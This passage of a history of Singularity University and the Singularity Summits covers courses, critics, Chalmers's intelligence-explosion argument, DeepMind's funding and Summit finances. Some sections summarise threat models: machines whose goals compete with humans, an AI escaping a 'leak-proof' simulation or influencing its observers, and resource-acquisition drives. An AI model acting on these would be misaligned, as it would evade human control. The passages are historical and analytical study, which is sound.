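The curriculum covered ten fields: forecasting; networks and computing; biotechnology; nanotechnology; medicine, neuroscience and human enhancement; AI and robotics; energy and ecology; space and physical sciences; policy, law and ethics; and finance and entrepreneurship. The University used the term "exponential technologies" for the faster-moving fields, whose performance it expected to keep multiplying. It had no undergraduates and no accreditation, so students paid for the lectures and the people they would meet rather than for a degree.

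Its main product was a summer course called the Graduate Studies Program, which lasted nine weeks in 2009 and ten from 2010. Tuition was $25,000, but Singularity University's *SU names GSP-09 students* (2009) records that 25 of the first 40 students had full or partial scholarships. More than 1,200 people had applied. Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the University hoped to enroll 120 students the next summer, but it took 80 from 1,600 applicants, according to *Singularity University*, an archived Wikipedia article from 2013. For the summer of 2011, 2,400 people applied for 80 places.

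The first class had an average age of 31. Half came from outside the United States, and just over a third were women. Terdiman's August 2009 CNET report, *At Singularity U., Brains Meet the Future*, lists doctors, chief executives and advisers to prime ministers among the students. Two students separately told him that the course was "like drinking from a firehose". Sarah Sclarsic, who had left medical school, valued the connections between fields. She had never considered that quantum computing might help model protein folding, and so help doctors design treatments for individual patients. V. J. Anma, an entrepreneur from Seattle, had come partly to meet investors and other founders.

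Between summers the University sold short courses to managers. The first began in November 2009 with about 30 participants, one of whom blogged about it in posts including *SU Exec Program day 2* (2009). The nine-day course consisted of three days in the classroom, three visiting Silicon Valley companies, two in workshops on particular industries and a closing day. The first day ran from breakfast at 7.30 a.m. to a social exercise that ended at 10.30 p.m., and covered AI, robotics, networking, computing and quantum computing.

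Merkle taught nanotechnology the next morning, in a 90-minute lecture that felt to the blogger like a college term. He began with real achievements, such as arranging single atoms into a company logo, and moved on to devices that nobody had built, including the artificial blood cells that Kurzweil had forecast at the first Summit. He admitted to failures, including a tiny gear so slippery that it would not hold together. He then explained that when a machine shrinks, gravity hardly matters, stiff parts become floppy, and heat shakes everything. He also presented his design for nine molecular tools that would assemble diamond atom by atom. He had analysed the side reactions on paper and thought "it ought to work."

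By 2012 a three-day course cost $5,000, or nearly $1,700 a day, compared with roughly $360 a day for the summer programme. About 50 people, including the second-richest man in Mexico and the actor Ashton Kutcher, attended the course that the Guardian journalist joined at the Fox film studios in Los Angeles. Diamandis told the journalist that billion-dollar companies were now appearing and folding "overnight", and an executive from Forbes said that chief executives were desperate to learn what was coming. Simon Levene, a venture capitalist with a Harvard MBA, thought the fee was cheap and said he had probably already learned more there than at Harvard.

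### A billion people in ten years

In the last few weeks of the 2009 summer programme, the students worked in four teams of ten on a project called "Ten to the Ninth Power". Each team had to find a way to use fast-moving technologies on a large problem, such as poverty or climate change, and affect a billion people within ten years. Singularity University (2009) described the results in a press release. One Global Voice would let people in poor countries build their own mobile-phone applications for education and trade. ACASA planned cheap 3D-printed houses. XIDAR would keep rescuers and victims in contact after a disaster knocked out the normal networks.

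The fourth team, Gettaround, planned to let people rent out their cars when they weren't using them, since most private cars spend most of their time parked. A driver would find a nearby car with an iPhone application and start it through a cheap kit that the owner had installed. The team reasoned that if enough people came to prefer access to cars over owning them, transport would use less energy, and that the scheme could later spread to developing countries. The project was less than two weeks old when Terdiman saw it, but it had already won a prize for the "best money-making iPhone app" at a developers' event and attracted the interest of venture capitalists.

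The students did turn it into a company, which dropped a "t" from the name to become Getaround and eventually went public. It still existed seventeen years later but was in serious trouble. secwatch.observer's *Getaround board and CRO resign; Jalbert named sole director, President, CFO* (2026), a summary of a regulatory filing, records that all five directors resigned on 26 August 2026. Craig Jalbert, who specialises in winding companies down, replaced them as sole director.

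Getaround lasted a long time for a company that began as a class exercise, and the University can fairly count it as evidence that its students started real businesses. But it never came near reaching a billion people, in ten years or even in seventeen. It also didn't depend on future technology, since the smartphones it relied on were already on sale.

### The case for optimism

Kurzweil and Diamandis argued that humanity's "grand challenges", such as disease, poverty, energy and the environment, are so large that only a technology whose power grows exponentially can meet them. They thought information technology was growing this way, and that other fields would too once their problems became problems of information. Kurzweil believed this had happened to medicine when biologists learned to read and edit genes. He opened the 2009 executive course with a point from his book, that people expect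 steady change and so underestimate exponential growth.

Diamandis also argued that the rate of innovation depends on how many people are communicating. He therefore welcomed the three billion people who would soon come online as "new minds", though others saw them as more mouths to feed. His favourite example was a Masai warrior with a mobile phone, who he said had better telecommunications than the president of the United States had 25 years earlier. His book *Abundance*, which predicted an end to scarcity, entered the New York Times bestseller list at number two in 2012.

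At the Los Angeles course, Diamandis asked the participants to choose a grand challenge, and the table working on food discussed artificial meat. Robert Hariri, a doctor who had founded a biotechnology company, said that scientists could already make a steak, but it would cost $20,000. If that cost halved every year, the steak would cost less than $20 after ten years, but if it fell by 5 per cent a year, it would still cost about $12,000. The case for abundance therefore depends on showing, for each challenge, that costs will fall as they have in computing. The Masai warrior's phone is not evidence of this for meat or clean water, because a phone is information technology. Craig Venter, who had helped to sequence the human genome and was trying to get fuel from algae, warned the same audience that such work was hard.

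### The New York Times article and the University's reply

In June 2010 The New York Times published "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday", a long article on Kurzweil and the University. It reported that Kurzweil meant to live for hundreds of years and resurrect his father, and that executives, inventors and investors were competing for places on courses that cost up to $25,000.

The University replied on its blog the same day. Ismail (2010) called the article "factually accurate" in *The New York Times explained*, but complained that its narrow focus could distract readers from the school's real purpose of using technology on global problems. He described the course due to start the following Saturday, without mentioning immortality. In the first week, experts would explain what people had already tried in home energy, clean water, food production and the reuse of waste. The students would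 then study the technologies, including what might be possible within ten years, and spend the second half of the course on team projects.

Ismail also defended the study of ideas that many readers would find far-fetched. He argued that even someone who thinks these events improbable should want a place to study them, because their effects would be so dramatic. Bostrom had used the same reasoning about human extinction at the first Summit. This reasoning is a good argument for research, but it does not support confident forecasts such as Kurzweil's graphs.

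In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science journalist John Horgan called the Times article an "enormous puff piece" on a cult. He objected to the suggestion that an idea deserves belief because successful people hold it, pointing out that he also knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists. He also disputed Kurzweil's claim that the brain must be fairly simple because its design fits into a genome that compresses to about 50 million bytes. He said that geneticists and neuroscientists kept finding deeper complexity, and that medicine had gained very little from the human genome ten years after its first draft.

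Horgan had the stronger argument. The size of the genome limits the length of the instructions, but not the work needed to discover what they build. But AI has since advanced a long way without a model of the brain, so the objection counts against the route Kurzweil expected more than against his dates for AI. It also has little bearing on the courses, because someone could reject everything Kurzweil wrote about immortality and still benefit from nine weeks studying biotechnology and computing.

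### What the courses said about danger

Ismail wrote in reply that the curriculum "spends significant time on the risks" as well as the benefits. He gave that year's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the financial crisis as examples, and did not mention AI.

The University employed people who had thought about catastrophe. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that aims to help humanity survive existential risks, counted nine of its people among the faculty and advisers, including Kurzweil, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Robert Freitas, who taught nanotechnology with Merkle. Some also had ties to the Institute. These affiliations are weak evidence of what they taught. Marc Goodman led the policy, law and ethics track, one of ten. Neil Jacobstein, who ran the software company Teknowledge, and the computer scientist Raj Reddy led the AI track. New Atlas interviewed Jacobstein about how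 people could avoid the outcomes they fear from superintelligent AI, but that was in 2016, well after these early courses.

The participants' accounts suggest that danger usually came up in audience questions or lecturers' asides. After Kurzweil's opening address in 2009, one executive asked what would happen when terrorists could redesign viruses as easily as doctors could disable them. The blogger wrote that Kurzweil "deftly swats down" such questions. Kurzweil attributed the worry to linear thinking and said that problems had stimulated technological solutions throughout history. The blogger found this hard to refute but was not entirely convinced.

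Kurzweil had given a much better answer in his book, where he took engineered viruses very seriously and called for heavy spending on defences. The executives seem to have heard the confidence but not the programme of work meant to justify it. A blogger's notes on one evening may leave out a good deal, but they suggest how the subject sounded to a newcomer.

The lecturers in Los Angeles were more worried. Dan Barry, a former astronaut who taught robotics, showed videos of swarming drones and walking machines, many funded by the American defence department. He expected armies to let the machines act on their own eventually, because human operators would be too slow. "And where does that end? Terminator," he said. Venter said that the Ebola virus has a very small genome and that no parent wants their child to be the first to make it. The journalist said that nobody had a practical way to prevent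 someone from making it. Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's work on driverless cars and had spoken at the first Summit, predicted that AI would match human abilities within about twenty years and that most jobs would disappear. He expected an explosion of art and music to follow.

Levene praised the course but thought that ethical and regulatory questions were "just being glossed over". He trusted neither the market nor governments to handle them and wanted international oversight. Barry and Venter had raised frightening possibilities from the stage, so his complaint was about emphasis. The participants were asked to solve grand challenges at their tables, but not to work out how to control a swarm of drones.

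Most of these dangers involved people misusing technology. The Institute's main concern was a machine that pursues the wrong goals even when nobody misuses it, and neither the blogger nor the journalist describes a session on that problem. Barry came closest with autonomous weapons, but those would be dangerous because somebody had built them to kill.

### How much of this concerned the singularity

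The courses looked about ten years ahead. The University promised executives a view of how technology might change their industries in five to ten years, and the student teams had ten years to reach their billion people. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, computing power would grow about a thousandfold between 2010 and 2020, but about 34 billionfold by 2045, his date for the singularity. He expected nearly all the changes he considered transformative, such as the merger of people with machines, to come after the period the courses covered, though he brought up the singularity in his opening addresses. In Los Angeles, where he appeared as a hologram, the journalist understood him to say that it was less than twenty years away, which was his date for human-level AI rather than for the singularity.

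*The Singularity Wars*, a post on LessWrong, the online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, appeared soon after the Institute changed its name. It argues that the University had little to do with the singularity even as Kurzweil defined it. Kurzweil wrote about a time when the human condition changes beyond recognition, while the University dealt mainly with the next generation of gadgets and methods. The writer considers this work important and reports that Yudkowsky called it "technoyay".

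A commenter replied that the University would surely disagree, since Kurzweil sees the singularity as the result of accelerating change. On that view, a school that helps people contribute to the acceleration, or at least keep up with it, is doing singularity work. The writer answered that Kurzweil puts great weight on the period when change becomes blindingly fast, whereas the University taught the comparatively slow stage before it. He then dropped the point, writing that the University had by then bought the brand and could use the word for accelerating change in general.

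The commenter's argument follows from Kurzweil's theory, in which the great change is the far end of a curve that people are already on. But the argument is too broad, because by the same standard every company that makes a faster chip is doing singularity work. It also treats preparation for the early part of the curve as preparation for the end. A manager who has learned to expect cheaper sensors and gene sequencing will probably run a better business in 2020, but has learned nothing about what to do when machines can outthink everyone in the company.

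On an undated help page, Singularity University answers the question of how its name relates to Kurzweil's singularity with "It's complicated." The University now uses its own definition, under which a singularity is any technological breakthrough, past or future, with consequences too large or complex for people to understand fully when it happens. By this definition there have been many singularities, presumably including the printing press. The emphasis on what people cannot foresee is closer to Vinge's event horizon than to Kurzweil's curves that predict a date, but Vinge was writing about greater-than-human minds, which the University's definition does not require.

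## The Summits from 2008 to 2012: speakers, subjects and audiences

### San Jose, 25 October 2008

Diamandis and Kurzweil both spoke at the third Summit, five weeks after the private conference where they founded the University. The Institute had cut the event to one day and moved it to the Montgomery Theater in San Jose, which the announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), called "intimate". About fifteen short sessions ran between nine and five.

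Most of the speakers described what computers and robots would soon do. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, expected Moore's law to hold until at least 2020. Dharmendra Modha of IBM said his laboratory had simulated a rat's brain at a tenth of its natural speed. He expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018, which did not happen. Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, won applause with a video of her robot Leonardo, which took account of the beliefs of people around it, including those it recognized as false. Wood (2008), who was in the audience, predicted in *The Singularity will go mainstream* that business plans without a section on the singularity would soon look incompetent.

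John Horgan, the science journalist who later criticised the University's press coverage, debated Kurzweil on stage. Horgan listed fields where progress had been flat: nuclear fusion, infectious disease, President Nixon's "war on cancer", gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. He also accused the singularity's advocates of using religious rhetoric, which he thought could damage science at a time when it needed public support.

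Kurzweil gave the answer he had given Norvig the year before, that only information technologies improve exponentially and that medicine was becoming one. He showed the graphs from his book, updated from around 2002 to 2007. Wood found him clear and restrained. But Horgan's examples were not about computing, so five more years of computing data did not address them. Regulators have since approved several gene therapies, so the lack of progress in 2008 did not mean permanent failure, but the graphs did not show when such treatments would come.

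Vernor Vinge had opened the day in conversation with a television reporter, Bob Pisani, hours before Kurzweil showed the same audience his trend lines. Vinge stood by his old forecast that the singularity would come by 2030 unless a disaster prevented it, but he said that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed." He recommended planning for several scenarios and reading more science fiction.

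The Institute's own worry was largely missing from the Summit. The announcement had listed Yudkowsky as a speaker, but MIRI's index of talks lists no session by him that year, and Wood's long account of the day does not mention one. Outsiders could easily mistake the Institute for part of Kurzweil's following. Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky for a website in 2008 and recalled in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the conversation "didn't go well" because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple.

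### New York, 3 and 4 October 2009

The fourth Summit drew more than 800 people to the 92nd Street Y in Manhattan for over thirty talks and panels, according to a press report collected in *Singularity Summit 2009* (Ross, 2009). The Summit's subject, according to its press release, was "increasing intelligence and accelerating change" (Singularity Summit, 2009), which was broad enough to include both the Institute's idea and Kurzweil's.

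Anna Salamon of the Institute gave the opening talk, "Shaping the intelligence explosion". She argued that biological brains have limited capacity, so people will build machines to solve problems beyond their own abilities. If the machines' goals differ from people's, she said, the machines will compete with people for resources. She said that nobody can control an intelligence explosion once it starts, so the builders have to put goals that help humans into the basic design beforehand. A sceptical reporter for the journal The New Atlantis called this a "fairly standard" speech about promise and peril, but admitted that the question of whether humanity might kill itself was important.

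Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, was much less worried. He expected AI to come from searching through all possible programs for useful ones. He reasoned that such a program would exist only to find new knowledge, so it would gain nothing by killing people. Omohundro had already answered this at the 2007 Summit when he described AI's drive to acquire resources, since a search for knowledge also uses matter and energy.

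Kurzweil had two talks on the programme. In the one that closed the first day, he answered the other speakers and overran by twenty minutes. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at the Australian National University, had argued that copying a human brain was not the way to superintelligence. Kurzweil replied that nobody thought the work would end with the copy, because engineers would learn from the copy how intelligence works. The New Atlantis's reporter doubted that copying something at a very low level would explain its higher-level structure. He also saw a few people try and fail to start a standing ovation for Kurzweil, but Popular Science's reporter described one that took time to die down.

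On the second day, Thiel asked the audience to vote on which of seven futures worried them most. The first six were killer robots, biological terrorism, runaway nanotechnology, a nuclear war between Israel and Iran that spread worldwide, a totalitarian world state and global warming. The seventh was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. Notaro voted for the seventh "with all seriousness", reasoning that a superintelligence could solve most of the other problems (*Singularity Summit Coverage*, 2009). According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, this was also Thiel's greatest fear, because he thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline.

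On the same day, Kurzweil gave a talk about his critics. The Institute's wealthy patron feared delay, but Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, called unfriendly AI, the Institute's own concern, the biggest threat to humanity because of its intelligence. He said people needed Friendly AI and should also merge with their machines.

### Chalmers's talk and paper

Chalmers first encountered these ideas as a student. In *The Singularity* (2010), he credits the invitation to the 2009 Summit with making him think about them further.

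In New York Chalmers proposed creating AI by evolution inside a simulated world, with designers repeatedly selecting the cleverest programs. The world would have to be "leak-proof", so that the programs could not discover their makers or escape too early. Once they were as intelligent as people, they would start to build something smarter than themselves, unless the first to surpass humans realised that this was a bad idea and stopped. People would then have to merge with the AI, live beside it as a lower form of life or switch it off. Chalmers preferred merging, by replacing a person's neurons with digital ones, one at a time, while the person stayed awake. A leak-proof world would be hard to make useful, because people would have to observe the AI to benefit from it, and it could influence them through anything they observed.

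The paper, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, is more careful. Chalmers defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
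2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban stops intelligent systems from building others. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's dates. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He believed the main obstacle was software, which made charts of hardware progress a poor guide.

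Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaves like a human would count as AI. Someone who thinks a nonphysical mind steers the brain could reject this, but Chalmers sees little evidence for that view. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

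The second premise depends on the method that produces the first AI, which must be "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects a learning algorithm or an evolutionary process to be extendible. He and Kurzweil were closer on this point than their exchange in New York suggested, since Chalmers accepts in the paper that emulated brains could help researchers find an extendible method.

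Good's argument supports the third premise. Chalmers makes the argument exact by supposing that each machine can design a successor that exceeds it by at least as much as it exceeds its own creator, so that enough steps add up to superintelligence. The crucial assumption, according to Chalmers, is what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

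The outcome depends heavily on whether each generation improves on the last by the same proportion. If each is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent is followed by one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point. Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission had raised the same question in 2007. Neither man had measurements to settle it, but Chalmers's version made clear which claim critics had to dispute.

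Some critics deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. Better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming, and any ability linked to programming will grow with it. He finds such a link plausible for science and less so for wisdom or happiness. This leaves open the Institute's question of whether an explosion would turn out well.

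Chalmers wrote that academics had mostly ignored the subject and that people had discussed it in internet forums, popular books and the Institute's workshops. He cited Yudkowsky's three schools and used "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. The journal invited other scholars to respond, and Chalmers's reply acknowledges 26 contributions. Emerson had said in 2006 that the Institute needed legitimacy before it could hire gifted researchers, and Chalmers's paper brought the Institute more academic attention than any conference talk could.

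### San Francisco, August 2010

The fifth Summit ran for two days at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco. MIRI gives no attendance figure for that year, but says that the event regularly attracted more than 800 people. The evening before, speakers and guests met in an apartment lent by Thiel. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, told a journalist there that either robots would kill people and everyone they loved, or people would "live forever". He added that clever people could make a strong case for each outcome.

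The programme leaned towards talks about living forever. Ellen Heber-Katz described a strain of mice that regenerate tissue, Lance Becker spoke on changing the boundary between life and death, and Ben Goertzel spoke on using AI against ageing. According to The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock had an early success with pictures of mating worms, beetles and squid, which he used to introduce his idea that humanity and its technology were becoming a single "superorganism".

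Goertzel, an AI developer and the Institute's former director of research, was hard to place on either side. He would not have been very surprised by a singularity in 2015, but thought it could take until 2100. He told The Independent that Kurzweil expected a gentle singularity in which life would go on much as before, but without disease or scarcity. Vinge thought that "all bets are off" once something ten times as intelligent as people exists. Although he was trying to build such an intelligence himself, Goertzel leaned towards Vinge's view and said that Kurzweil and others played down "the irreducible uncertainty" of making one.

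Demis Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist from London who had been a chess prodigy and video game designer, was calmer. He was interested in the singularity but did not count himself a believer, and found the idea "a bit Californian". He expected "some amazing breakthroughs by 2020" but thought AI was so far from being dangerous that researchers needed to do much more work before they could even analyse the dangers.

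### How DeepMind met Peter Thiel

Hassabis had come to San Francisco to raise money. He was starting a company with Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand, and Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a program that can do any intellectual task a person can. His talk was the company's first public appearance, since the opening slide had a small DeepMind logo. Hodson, who interviewed 25 people for his account but not Hassabis, writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and that the lecture was "an alibi" for a minute with Thiel.

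In his talk, Hassabis said that one group of researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought, which were too subtle to capture that way. Another group was copying the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to tearing open a computer and watching its transistors to learn how Microsoft Excel works. He wanted to borrow the brain's general methods instead. As one example, he cited recent evidence that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. DeepMind later trained its game-playing programs partly by having them replay their past experience.

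Legg spoke about how to measure intelligence in any kind of system. He also joined Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the psychologist John Tooby on a panel about narrow and general intelligence.

Accounts of how the founders reached Thiel differ in emphasis. Hassabis has described talking to Thiel about chess at a party at Thiel's home. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding from* (2023), which draws on a New York Times report, he told Thiel that bishops and knights have the same value but different strengths, and that the best players understand this. He knew Thiel loved chess and said he had prepared for the meeting for a year. Thiel invited the three founders back the next day.

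Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, gives the Institute a larger role. According to *Book Review*, a review on Substack, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The two versions are compatible, because Yudkowsky could have introduced them at the party and Hassabis could then have talked about chess. The party may have been the reception in Thiel's apartment the night before the Summit. If so, Hassabis won Thiel's attention before his lecture, and the invitation mattered more than what he said in it.

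Hodson puts DeepMind's first funding at £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Business Insider gives Thiel's share as about $2.25 million, which is nearly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis recalled that Thiel decided to invest at their first pitch meeting. According to Shortform (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund, who championed the investment when most people regarded AI as a dead end.

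Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who spoke at the Summit in 2011 and 2012, also invested in DeepMind. He wrote in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had missed the first round but joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, reports that by late 2012 Thiel found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream to put more money in. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million.

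DeepMind's founders already had a plan, a name and a logo when they came to the Summit, and Hassabis could perhaps have found another investor. But Thiel had rarely if ever backed a company outside the United States, and Hassabis sought him out at the Summit because the Institute had made it a place where a billionaire would listen to someone talk about AGI. The conference put the founders of one of the first serious attempts to build AGI in touch with their main early investor, although the Institute believed that nobody should build such a machine before learning how to make it safe.

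Hassabis had found the word "singularity" too Californian, but he eventually adopted it. In June 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would probably realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Two months later Google announced that he was handing over day-to-day control of DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

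### New York 2011 and San Francisco 2012

The sixth Summit took place in New York on 15 and 16 October 2011, eight months after IBM's computer Watson had beaten the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* David Ferrucci, who had led Watson's development, spoke about it twice, once with his colleague Dan Cerutti. Ken Jennings, one of the defeated champions, talked about computers that "think", and Kurzweil described Watson as a step towards passing the Turing test.

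The economist Tyler Cowen gave a talk on his book *The Great Stagnation* and then debated it with Vassar. The book argued nearly the opposite of accelerating change, that American innovation and growth had been slowing since the 1970s because people had already used up the easy gains. The Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov also spoke, presenting a project to achieve immortality by 2045, the year for which Kurzweil had forecast the singularity. Yudkowsky went through the open problems in Friendly AI, which he thought somebody needed to solve before the advanced AI he feared arrived.

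The Institute hired the Masonic Center on Nob Hill in San Francisco for the last Summit, on 13 and 14 October 2012, and expected more than 800 people, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Singularity Summit 2012 Registration Now Open* (2012). An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation describes hundreds of listeners, including engineers from Google and IBM, hedge-fund analysts and defence contractors who were building AI.

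The 2012 audience heard the psychologist Steven Pinker on the history of violence and the animal scientist Temple Grandin on how different people think. The science writer Carl Zimmer spoke about viruses, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, answered questions. Michael Anissimov, one of the organisers, told Gizmodo (2012) that they had made an extra effort to find speakers from many backgrounds while keeping the focus on AI, biotechnology and the longer-term future. In 2006 he had insisted that everyone in the Institute's circle was "horribly afraid" of the singularity, but his account of the 2012 programme did not mention danger.

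Two talks did address the old disagreement. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, spoke about the singularity's "promise and peril". Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined how people predict when AI will arrive. Kurzweil, who had been predicting its arrival date for years, spoke at the same meeting about how to create a mind.

### Counting the talks

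Two months after the University bought the Summit, Joshua Fox wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that the conference had "always" been off-topic for the Institute and closer to the University's interests. This can be checked against the titles of the talks. The table covers the sessions in MIRI's index and two missing from it: Ned Seeman's 2009 talk on DNA, listed in that year's programme, and a 2010 debate on emulating biological systems, listed in a LessWrong index, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. The table leaves out introductions and sessions with no subject in the title.

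Each talk is classified by its title, or by listeners' reports if the title is vague. "AI risk" covers the dangers of advanced AI and ways to make it turn out well. "AI capability" covers building, measuring or predicting machine intelligence, including computers, robots and brain emulation. "Life extension and biology" includes medicine, genetics, brain science and human enhancement. Talks whose titles only hint at AI risk are counted as AI risk, which favours the Institute.

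| Year | AI risk | AI capability | Life extension and biology | Other | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 2007 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| 2008 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 2009 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 31 |
| 2010 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| 2011 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 2012 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 15 |

Of the 30 talks at the first two Summits, 12 were about AI risk, compared with only 9 of the 107 at the next five. Some of these classifications are doubtful. David Hanson's 2010 talk on "Friendly A.I.", for example, was mainly about making robots lovable. Without the doubtful cases, the counts are 8 of 30 and 5 of 107, so the share falls either way. There were no talks on life extension and biology in the first two years, but 10 of the 22 talks in 2010 were on those subjects.

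Fox's claim therefore holds for most of the Summit's years, but not for all of them, as "always" implied. In 2006 and 2007 much of the programme dealt with the Institute's concerns. From 2008 audiences heard mainly about computing, medicine, economics and science in general, much as classes at the University did. In 2009 a reporter for The New Atlantis skipped the first talks on the second morning because they seemed to have so little to do with the singularity.

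The count is too strict in excluding talks on AI capability, because people who worry about AI also need to know how close it is. With those talks included, 41 of the 107 later talks concerned AI, which is still a minority. Fox's complaint also covered the Institute's own speakers, who often talked about rationality or scientific method instead. In 2010, for instance, Vassar spoke on "the Darwinian method" and Yudkowsky on humanism.

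Fox called the Summit the Institute's main publicity tool, because famous scientists who appeared there made the Institute look serious even if they did not share its views. One commenter who had donated to the Institute found it strange to offer a stage to people "who didn't really agree with us". Yet Chalmers and Hassabis, the two speakers with the clearest influence afterwards, both came from outside the Institute.

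After the 2011 Summit, participants in a workshop drew up research questions about AI risk, which Salamon and Muehlhauser later published. One question, quoted in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, was how hard it would be to create Friendly AI.

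## Money and people the two organisations shared

### What the Summit cost and earned

The Summit's finances changed along with its programme. The free meeting at Stanford in 2006 cost $110,000, and the Institute and its sponsors paid all of it. This figure comes from a comment under Yudkowsky's post *Singularity Summit 2008* by someone who seems to have known the accounts. The same person wrote that ticket sales in 2007 raised only $50,000. At $50 each, that is about 1,000 tickets. This fits Omohundro's estimate of the audience much better than Bailey's 600, though $50,000 is clearly a round figure.

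The commenter assumed that the two-day Summit of 2007 had cost more than the first. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) gives a slightly lower figure, $101,577, from the Institute's tax return. This LessWrong post, by someone with no connection to the organisation, reviews the Institute's Form 990s, the yearly returns that American charities file. The cost of the 2007 Summit appears in several parts of the return, so the two figures may not cover the same things. On either figure, tickets paid for less than half of the event.

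Yudkowsky therefore had good reason to write in 2008, while preparing his readers for a higher ticket price, that the Summits had been media successes but not "fundraising successes". Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, told a mailing list that there would be only 500 places. Two donors, one of them Thiel, promised to add two dollars for every dollar spent on registration. The first version of this news named Brian Cartmell, another regular donor, as the second, but a correction removed him. The match made registration a way to raise money from the Institute's own patrons, who would supply two-thirds of the money each ticket brought in.

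Myers (2009) reported for Forbes, in *Machine Intelligence*, that a weekend ticket in 2009 cost $498, ten times the price two years earlier. If all of the more than 800 attendees had paid that much, the Institute would have taken about $400,000. It probably took far less. The tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* start in 2010, when the Institute's income from its programmes was $158,891, or roughly $200 a head for an audience of 800. Unless the ticket price had dropped sharply, many people paid a reduced price or nothing.

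Programme income then rose to $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that the University had acquired the Summit, and programme income fell to $1,203 in 2013. Nearly all of the income in the previous two years must therefore have come from the Summit, though a little may have been fees for rationality workshops, which the Institute handed to a separate organisation at about the time of the acquisition.

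It is harder to establish whether the Summit made a profit. *SIAI—An Examination* reports a surplus in 2010, but its writer did not yet have that year's return and had been talking to the Institute's staff. The claim is plausible because income had tripled since 2007. ProPublica's figures cannot confirm it, as they do not separate the Summit's costs from the rest of the Institute's spending. They show that Yudkowsky's description was out of date by 2011, when the Summit brought in up to 30 per cent of the Institute's income before costs.

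The Summit may also have raised money indirectly, by introducing the Institute to rich people. Gifts to the Institute began to grow quickly in 2006, the year of the first Summit, thanks to several new large donors. However, Thiel had already offered $100,000 in matching funds that February, three months before the Summit at Stanford, which weakens the timing as evidence that the Summit brought in donors.

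### Two budgets

The University was much richer than the Institute, though it was eight years younger. The data site Siviq reproduces the University's 2011 tax return, which also includes most of the figures for 2010.

| Organisation and year | Gifts | Tickets or course fees | Total income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institute, 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $914,898 |
| Institute, 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $946,356 |
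| University, 2010 | $2,122,419 | $2,440,645 | $4,604,745 |
| University, 2011 | $1,475,114 | $2,919,177 | $4,444,983 |

The totals include small amounts of other income. In both years the University took in about five times as much as the Institute. The Institute's income jumped to $1.63 million in 2012, but $332,324 of that came from selling assets that ProPublica's summary does not identify.

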